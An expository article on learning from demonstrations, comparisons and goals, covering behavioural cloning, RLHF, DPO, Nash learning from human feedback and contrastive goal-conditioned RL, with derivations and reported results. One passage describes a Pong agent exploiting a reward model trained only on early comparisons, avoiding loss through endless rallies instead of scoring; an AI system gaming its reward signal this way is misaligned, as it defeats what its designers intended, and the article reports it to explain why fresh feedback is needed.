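Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from an expert, uses no reward. A program treats each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as its label, then trains by supervised learning. It doesn't need to explore, have a model of the environment or solve a reinforcement learning problem. Supervised fine-tuning of language models on expert answers is a form of behavioural cloning.

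The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake on 1% of steps in situations like the expert's. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make about one in a run of 100 steps. But a mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, such as the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it drives wrongly on about 37 of the 100 steps on average.

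Study notes titled *Inverse RL* describe the standard remedy, an algorithm called DAgger. The program drives, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on these answers too. These include examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. This method takes more of the expert's time, and judging the right steering angle without holding the wheel can be difficult.

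In Abbeel and Ng's grid, an agent that inferred the reward needed far fewer demonstrations than one that copied the expert in cells where it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. The comparison somewhat favours inference, because the inferring agent already knew how the grid worked and which blocks might matter. Two other copying agents in the same test generalised between neighbouring cells, but they never reached the expert's performance because they used a single rule for each block, which was too crude.

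Copying also fails to capture the purpose of the actions. If the last door is locked, a clone of the corridor expert keeps walking into it. An agent with an inferred reward can work out something else to do, although it may go the wrong way, as in the example of the two rewards. Copying is often the better choice when demonstrations are plentiful and the agent will work in much the same conditions as the expert, because it avoids the extra assumptions that inference needs.

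### Where the number remains

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward from behaviour instead of having someone specify it. For example, a program can infer how heavily to penalise collisions from how a person drives. The reward is still a scalar, and the program usually has to compute more than one, since most methods train agents on one candidate reward after another. In adversarial imitation, the reward comes from a network that scores how expert-like an action looks. Behavioural cloning uses no reward, but like all supervised learning it still uses a training score.

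The method also assumes that the expert's goal has an equivalent reward, which isn't always true. Suppose the owner of the house with two windows demonstrates how to keep exactly one open. In half the rounds they open the front window and shut the back one, and in the other half they do the reverse. If the state records only which window the robot is at, the program learns that the owner opens each window half the time. The maximum-entropy policy that matches those averages decides at random at each window, so in half its rounds it leaves both windows open or both shut. A program that copied the owner directly and could remember what it had done at the front window would leave exactly one open every time.

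## Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to demonstrate. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, and writing a reward function for a good backflip isn't much easier, but most people who watch two attempts can say which was better. Several methods train agents on such judgements. The earliest convert them into a reward function. Later methods don't fit a separate reward function, and some don't assume that a consistent one exists.

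### A backflip from 900 comparisons

A person could watch an agent and supply the reward at every step, but agents often need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is impractical for a person to grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by training a neural network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements. After learning from a few hundred human choices, the reward model can grade as many steps as the agent needs.

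Three processes ran at the same time. The agent practised, trying to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicted. The software showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips from this practice. The reward model learned from the person's choices. People could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. The software discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare, so the reward model ranked those clips without any human opinion about them.

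To turn choices into rewards, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \sigma(R_1 - R_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

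This is the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations with only two trajectories to choose from. If the totals differ by 3, the model predicts that people choose the better clip 95% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only differences matter, so the choices never determine the zero point of the rewards.

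The researchers used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They used 800 to teach another robot to move forward on one leg. They made these comparisons themselves, but in most other tests they used contractors, who needed three to five seconds per pair.

Those other tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. They also removed the rule that ends a run when a robot falls over, because the agent could have learned something about the goal from it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing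 game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

The reward model needed fresh comparisons throughout training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, the agent changed its behaviour until the reward model was grading clips unlike any it had learned from. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it played extremely long rallies.

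### What a comparison leaves out

A choice between two clips conveys about one bit of information, so the backflip required roughly 900 bits. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that a comparison doesn't reveal how much better the preferred clip is or whether either clip is any good. If both attempts at a backflip end with the robot on its back, a person can only call them equal.

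Kharyal and colleagues instead have people rate single runs as, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". The program picks one run from each class, ranks them by the return its reward model predicts, and adjusts the model until the ranking matches the ratings. In simulated locomotion tasks, this method matched or outperformed earlier ones based on ratings or comparisons. They also cite studies in which people found ratings less tiring than comparisons.

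Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. This is compatible with the finding about sorting runs into three classes, since sorting is much easier than giving each run an exact score. Both kinds of feedback are used to train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The reward inside the policy

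Developers of language models adopted this approach under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to a prompt $x$, a person picks one, and a reward model learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

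The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the language model before this stage. The KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's answers, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. Without the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, the policy could drift towards answers that the reward model can't score reliably, as happened in Pong.

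RLHF requires a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning program that keeps generating new answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that needs neither, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It follows from the objective above in a few steps.

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

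Now define a policy that starts from the reference and makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

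The formula for $r$ also works in the other direction. Given any policy, it yields a reward for which that policy is the best one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. If people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the probability of that choice is

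$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

DPO trains the language model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under this formula. The loss for each pair is $-\log P$. This is supervised learning on a fixed set of comparisons, so the model never has to generate an answer during training.

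Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the log-ratios are +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the other. The policy then gives the preferred answer about 7.4 times as often as the reference does, and the other about 0.37 times as often. The rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a difference of 0.3, so the predicted probability of the person's choice is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$. For that probability to reach 90%, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. If each answer has 100 words, the policy can reach that difference by making every word of the preferred answer only about 12% more likely than the reference does, and every word of the other about 10% less likely.

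The gradient reveals what the reward does during training. For each pair, DPO changes the parameters along

$$\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w) \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right],$$

where $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. In the example, the factor in front is $0.1 \times 0.43 = 0.043$. The update is the same as REINFORCE would make if it gave the preferred answer a reward of +0.043 and the other a reward of −0.043. As the implicit rewards come to favour the preferred answer more strongly, the factor shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate if they left this weighting out.

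Rafailov et al. proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model can be written as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore makes the same assumption as RLHF, that some scalar explains people's choices. Because DPO's implicit reward leaves out the prompt term, it can rank two answers to the same prompt but can't compare answers to different prompts, such as one about tax and one about gardening.

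Researchers nevertheless often call such methods reward-free. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term for its own method, which modifies DPO's loss to limit the size of each policy change, but its comparison of methods lists the reward as "implicit". The term is accurate if it means that nobody supplies a reward or trains a separate reward model. But the method still computes a training score for every answer, and if the Bradley–Terry assumption is correct, the goal has an equivalent reward.

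### Answers that beat each other in a circle

That assumption can fail even when every person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in voting.

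No set of scores fits these majorities, just as none fits an owner who prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee. The three people violate the transitivity axiom as a group, although none of them does individually. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, and so predicts that either answer in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred.

With larger groups, small imbalances can decide the result. Suppose 34 people hold the first ranking, 33 the second and 33 the third. A wins slightly more of its comparisons than B or C, so its score is slightly higher. A policy that only maximises this score always gives answer A, although 66 of the 100 people would rather have C. If one person moves from the first ranking to the second, the policy switches to B every time. The KL penalty makes the policy much less sensitive to these imbalances. With $\beta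 = 0.1$ and a reference that gives the three answers equally often, the policy for the original 100 people would give A 38% of the time, B 33% and C 29%.

The scores also depend on which pairs people compared. In the circle of three people, suppose the data contain only comparisons of A with B and of B with C. The Bradley–Terry model gives A two-to-one odds of beating B, and B the same odds of beating C. Multiplying these gives A four-to-one odds of beating C, or an 80% chance, although A actually beats C only a third of the time.

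How often such circles occur is less certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of a circle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. One version of the proof assumes that each person ranks the answers completely at random, and another lets some answers be more popular. People who largely agree, for instance about which answers are factually wrong, should produce fewer circles.

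Language models that act as judges can also have circular preferences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some of these inconsistencies as a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like those of the three people above, and recovers the separate rankings from the combined choices. This suggests keeping scalar scores but using a different set for each group or way of judging.

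### A mixture that loses to none

Another remedy is to drop the scores and model the comparisons directly. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Since the model doesn't have to derive its predictions from one score per answer, it can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the transitivity built into most other models as a decisive disadvantage.

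The preference model defines a game between two policies. Each gives an answer, and the payoff is the probability that a person prefers it to the other's. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both players use this policy, neither can gain by changing to another one, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Such a policy always exists, but it may have to choose at random.

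In the circle of three, a policy gives the answers A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against A, the answer C wins two thirds of the time, B wins one third and A wins half, so the policy wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(c - b)$. This probability is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(a - c)$ against B and $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(b - a)$ against C. To win at least half the time against each answer, the policy needs $c \ge b$, $a \ge c$ and $b \ge a$, so all three probabilities must be a third.

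This solution is also stable. With the earlier groups of 34, 33 and 33 people, when one person changes their ranking, the mixture shifts only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C. No fixed reward can single out such a mixture, for the same reason that none can single out random play in rock-paper-scissors.

People may not want a mixture, since someone who asks a question once has a one-in-three chance of getting the answer they like least. If the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, giving each group its favourite answer satisfies everybody. The mixture makes more sense when one policy has to serve every group without information about who belongs to which.

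### The win rate as a training score

Finding the equilibrium still requires numbers. At each update, Munos and colleagues generate an answer $y$ from the current policy and a rival answer $y'$ from a second policy, then change the parameters along

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \left( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right).$$

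This method is again REINFORCE, with the predicted preference as the reward, one half as the baseline, and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues write that the preference signal "serves as a reward".

Unlike an ordinary reward, this score changes with the policy. The table shows how often each answer in the circle of three wins against two different policies. One policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the other gives all three equally often.

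| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the 60/20/20 policy | Against the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

When a policy mostly answers A, the answer C scores best. As C becomes more common, B starts to score best, and after that A. When the policy gives all three answers equally often, they score the same, so the scores give no reason to change the policy.

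With plain self-play, the policy may keep circling this point without settling. Munos and colleagues avoid this by drawing the rival answers from a blend of the current policy and the reference. They prove that, in the simple case where the program stores a probability for every answer, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. The penalty also ensures that the game has only one such equilibrium.

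Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) use an even simpler score in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), compares each new trajectory with a small collection of recent ones, usually 10 to 100. The share of comparisons it wins becomes its reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on that reward. The method needs only one policy because the game is the same for both players. With fixed data, it would also need a trained preference model, but in the experiments the result of each comparison was computed directly by a program.

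The experiments compared SPO with an agent trained on a reward model that received fresh comparisons throughout training. When the combined preferences of three groups of simulated raters formed a cycle, SPO found almost exactly the right mixture of options, while the reward model led to a policy that nearly always chose one. In another task, the goal was to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the total from the last quarter of the run below a limit. SPO consistently learned to collect most of its reward early. The other agent often failed to, because its reward model was Markov and couldn't express a condition on one part of a run.

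SPO matched or beat the reward model when a true reward determined the comparisons, even though this is the ideal case for a reward model. But when Swamy and colleagues flipped some comparisons at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, so individual errors tend to average out. The experiments also assumed that comparisons were easy to collect, which is true when a program makes them but not when people do.

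For language models, the evidence from this early work is thin. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, with PaLM 2, a large language model, as the judge. Their best version's summaries beat those of an RLHF model 60% of the time, while those from plain self-play did so 49% of the time. They warn that a fair comparison is difficult because the results also depend on the quality of the preference model and the reward model, and say they didn't intend to show that either approach is superior.

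### Results with and without a reward model

There is far more evidence on DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with RLHF using PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. However, the models had at most six billion parameters. For the dialogue test, the researchers couldn't get the available PPO model to do better than a base model of 2.8 billion parameters, so they compared DPO with a substitute.

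DPO's simplicity made it popular. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it the most widely adopted approach to training on preferences. Recent comparisons, though, have often favoured methods that score fresh answers with an explicit reward:

- *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports one study in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO and another in which DPO could match PPO when the preference data were good. Better data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The survey puts the training cost of PPO at four to eight times as much.
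- *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions. SGRPO, a relative of the GRPO algorithm, which scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ranking of methods changed between models of three and seven billion parameters, so a result at one size may not hold at another.
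- *Align2Speak* (2025) compared GRPO with DPO in a speech generator. The character error rate was 0.56 with GRPO and 0.89 with DPO, although the margins of error overlapped slightly. When the generator used guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of its input, the rates were almost equal at 0.53 and 0.55. GRPO still matched the intended speaker's voice better.

Studies that compare DPO with methods that use an explicit reward usually change two things at once, because those methods also train on new answers from the current policy, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes much of DPO's weakness to this difference in data. If the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the data, DPO gets no feedback on them, but RLHF does because its reward model can generalise to answers that nobody compared.

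Suppose the starting model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts. A fixed collection of a thousand of its answers almost certainly won't include one. A policy that trains on its own answers may first learn to give good ones, which makes excellent ones more common, until it has some to compare. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, poor coverage can hurt a method that learns only from the starting model's answers exponentially more than one that collects new comparisons as it trains. The second method is a version of DPO, so the gain doesn't require a separate reward model.

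A separate reward model can also help because, in DPO, the same network has to represent both the policy and the reward. For example, a very limited language model might only be able to learn to favour longer or shorter answers. Suppose that, for one prompt, people's true scores are 3 for a short answer, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a long one. If 98% of the comparisons are between the medium and long answers, DPO mostly learns to favour longer answers. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the short answer only about 11% of the time, and the average score falls from 1.33 to about 0.95. A separate reward model can give each answer its own score, and reinforcement learning on those scores then shifts the policy towards shorter answers, which raises the average.

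*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO can reverse people's preferences or end up worse than the starting model whenever the policy is too limited to represent the true reward, which the paper describes as the typical case. In the same analysis, an idealised version of the two-stage method never lowers the average reward, but this guarantee does not cover a reward model with errors of its own.

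If the reward model is the weaker network, the advantage can reverse. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF, standard DPO and DPO with fresh comparisons can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy can represent. It also constructs a case where the true reward is sparse, meaning that only a few features matter, and RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that the better method depends on the models' expressiveness, the amount of data and the errors in the assumptions.

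A reward model can help even though it learns about people's preferences only from the same comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations and found most support for one based on the difference in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much faster than solving it. If judging answers is similarly easier than writing them, a program can learn a good judge from relatively few comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are best according to some simple judge. On this account, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging is as hard as producing.

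DPO can also use fresh answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) studies versions in which the model that generates the answers is updated to match the model in training at regular intervals, from every step to much less often. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes an alternative to DPO, notes that many papers in favour of fresh answers still consider DPO useful in this form. When preferences form a circle, repeated DPO with frequent updates may even find the mixture on average, as Swamy and colleagues suggested in their work on SPO. But people are too slow to compare each new pair of answers during training, so the developer usually needs a program to judge them, and that program may well be a reward model.

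## Learning to reach a given state

Teaching even a single backflip by comparing attempts takes hundreds of judgements. If a task is finished when the world reaches a certain state, the designer can instead give one example of that state, without scoring any attempts. For instance, a robot that has to move a block from one bin to another can receive the block's coordinates in the second bin, or a photograph of it there.

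Such a robot uses a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which takes the current state $s$ and a goal state $g$ as inputs. One network can then learn to reach many goals. This approach goes back to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes it as replacing the scalar reward with a goal.

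### Counting failures as successes

The simplest way to train a goal-conditioned policy still uses a reward, which is 1 when the agent is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent almost never gets close enough, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a remedy called hindsight experience replay. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to the left end of a table but only gets it to the middle. The training program stores this run twice, once with the original goal and once with the middle as the goal. The second copy counts as a success and earns a reward. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes this as turning sparse rewards into dense ones. The robot learns to push blocks to the middle, which is a step towards pushing them further.

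Relabelling can also make the agent overestimate its chance of success. Suppose a robot throws balls at a basket and one throw in ten goes in. The program relabels the nine misses as successes at hitting various spots on the floor. A throw is relabelled with the basket as its goal only if it went in, so every relabelled throw with that goal is a success. The original copies of the misses reduce this error but don't remove it. *ARCHER* (2018) compares the problem to hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened, and tries to counter it by adjusting the rewards.

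### Telling real futures from random ones

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to train on relabelled runs without computing a reward. A network learns to tell what really happened after an action from what happened at some other time. For a state $s$ and action $a$ from the stored runs, the program makes two kinds of pairs:

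- A positive pair combines $(s,a)$ with a state that the agent visited later in the same run. The program looks one step ahead with probability $1-\gamma$, two steps ahead with probability $\gamma(1-\gamma)$, and so on. With a discount of 0.9, it looks ten steps ahead on average.
- A negative pair combines $(s,a)$ with a later state drawn at random from all the stored experience.

One network turns $(s,a)$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the possible future state $s_f$ into a list of the same length, $\psi(s_f)$. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, $f(s,a,s_f) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ from the Bradley–Terry model converts the score into a predicted probability that the pair is positive. Training maximises

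$$\log \sigma\big(f(s,a,s_f^+)\big) + \log\big(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,s_f^-))\big),$$

where $s_f^+$ comes from a positive pair and $s_f^-$ from a negative one. This is ordinary supervised learning, and the labels cost nothing because the program made the pairs itself.

To see what the score estimates, let $p(g \mid s,a)$ be the probability that a positive pair for $(s,a)$ contains the state $g$, and let $p(g)$ be the same probability for a negative pair, which is the base rate of $g$. The program makes equal numbers of both kinds, so among the pairs that contain $g$, the share of positive ones is

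$$\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)}.$$

The best possible prediction is this share. Setting $\sigma(f)$ equal to it and solving for $f$ gives

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Suppose a robot at a fork in a corridor has turned left and right equally often, and these turns are all the data. The program draws 100 later states for each turn, and the table shows where they were.

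| Later state | After left | After right | Base rate | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| Office | 10 | 50 | 30 | −1.10 | 0.51 |
| Hall | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

For every 100 positive and 100 negative pairs that start with a right turn, 50 positive and 30 negative pairs contain the office. The best estimate of the probability that such a pair is positive is therefore 50/80, or 62.5%, which corresponds to a score of 0.51.

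The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for its goal, so a robot heading for the office turns right. The base rate doesn't affect this choice. The two office scores differ by 1.61, the logarithm of 5, because the robot is five times as likely to reach the office after a right turn as after a left turn. But scores for different goals aren't comparable. The office has a higher score after a right turn than the kitchen has after a left turn, although the robot is less likely to reach the office after turning right than the kitchen after turning left. DPO's implicit rewards for answers to different prompts aren't comparable either.

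The scores also mix runs with different goals. If the robot often turned right on its way elsewhere, those runs lower the estimated chance of reaching the office. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the policy still improves, apart from a small error, if the program discards runs in which the agent would have acted very differently had it been aiming for the state it reached. This filter could hurt performance in practice, so they left it out of their main experiments.

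### The reward behind the goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning never computes a reward, but its goal has an equivalent one. Pay the agent $1-\gamma$ for each step it spends at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Counting time from the state that follows the action, the expected return is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = g\}\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = g).$$

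The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{s_t = g\}$ is 1 when the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of being there. The right-hand side is the discounted probability of being at the goal, $p(g \mid s,a)$. If the discount is the agent's chance of surviving each step, as Ivanov suggests, this is the probability that the agent is at the goal when its run ends. The similarity score is therefore the logarithm of a value, minus a constant that depends only on the goal.

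With a discount of 0.9, an agent that arrives after ten steps and stays has a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. One that arrives after five steps but passes straight through has a value of $0.1 \times 0.9^5$, or about 0.06.

When positions are continuous, an agent almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, so the program uses probability densities instead of probabilities. Unlike hindsight experience replay, it then doesn't need a rule for how close to the given state is close enough.

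Eysenbach and colleagues compared their contrastive learning method with hindsight relabelling, behavioural cloning on relabelled runs and other methods in simulated mazes and robot tasks. When agents were given coordinates, only contrastive learning solved the hardest task, moving an object from one bin to another. When they were given camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on that task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress on either. A model that predicted future states directly was best at steering a four-legged "ant" robot through a maze, probably because the goal there was just two coordinates.

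### One hard goal

Researchers usually give a goal-conditioned agent a range of goals, including easy ones, so that it can work up to the hard ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave a contrastive agent the same hard goal in every run. They expected this to work badly, since the scores for a goal the agent has never reached should be meaningless.

The experiments used four simulated tasks. An agent that acted at random never succeeded in 600,000 runs of each robot-arm task or in 400,000 runs of the maze. The table shows the average number of runs the contrastive agent needed to succeed for the first time.

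| Task | Runs before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Find the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 15,895 |

The agent did better than one that trained on a range of goals chosen by people. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rarely reached the goals, whether it used a reward given only near the goal, hindsight relabelling or a detailed hand-written reward. Other researchers had already solved the arm tasks with detailed rewards, so the last result doesn't mean that such rewards can't work. Liu and colleagues checked that SAC's reward rose during training.

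Long before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand around, then nudge the object, then pick it up. Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why. They found that exploration became much less effective when a single network produced the score directly, without the two lists.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, proposed an explanation. Suppose that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow. Then

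$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\psi(s_f)^\top \psi(g)\right].$$

The agent therefore maximises, up to a constant factor, a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward for each state is its similarity to the goal. At the start of training, the network gives all states nearly the same list, so every place resembles the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes them less similar to it, and unvisited places become more attractive by comparison. When the agent reaches the goal, training raises the similarity of the states along the path it took.

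Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by giving one patch of a maze the same list of numbers as the goal. The agent went there far more often, and made detours to it even on runs in which it reached the real goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a simple version with no neural network explored well when it stored a list of numbers for each state. With a single similarity number for each pair of states, it needed about 100 times as many samples. The lists matter for learning, but the agent still chooses its actions by a scalar computed from them. (Other methods drive exploration by measuring information, which this one doesn't do.)

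### A thousand layers

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have between two and five layers, far fewer than those in language models. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with many more. They measured how many of the 1,000 steps in each run an agent spent near its goal. These are some of their results:

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
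|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows an improvement of about a thousandfold, but only because the shallow network almost never reached the goal. Even the deep network spent just about 6% of its time there.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. With 256, it learned to vault over the wall of the U-shaped maze. Results in that maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although only the networks that compute the score were that deep. The policy network had 512 layers because training was unstable with more. Training at the full depth took 134 hours, compared with about three hours with four layers.

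The deep contrastive agents beat every other method on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, the humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, but the contrastive agent eventually caught up. SAC gained nothing from more than four layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks are better suited to sorting pairs into positive and negative than to predicting numerical values.

The benefit of depth also depends on good data. When a shallow agent collected the experience, a deep network learned from it about as badly as a shallow one did. Extra layers also helped little on fixed datasets.

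### Reaching a goal and staying there

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) compared these deep contrastive agents with a method that predicts how many steps the agent will take to reach the goal. That method also has an equivalent reward of −1 for every step until the agent arrives.

In its original form, this method trains an agent only to arrive quickly. A simulated humanoid controlled by a 32-layer network reached its target in every run but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at full speed and fell over. A robot arm hit a cube so hard that the cube slid past its target. The researchers changed the method so that an arrival counted only if the agent stayed at the goal for a set number of steps in a row. When they required 32 steps, the humanoid slowed as it approached and spent nearly 600 of its 1,000 steps at the target.

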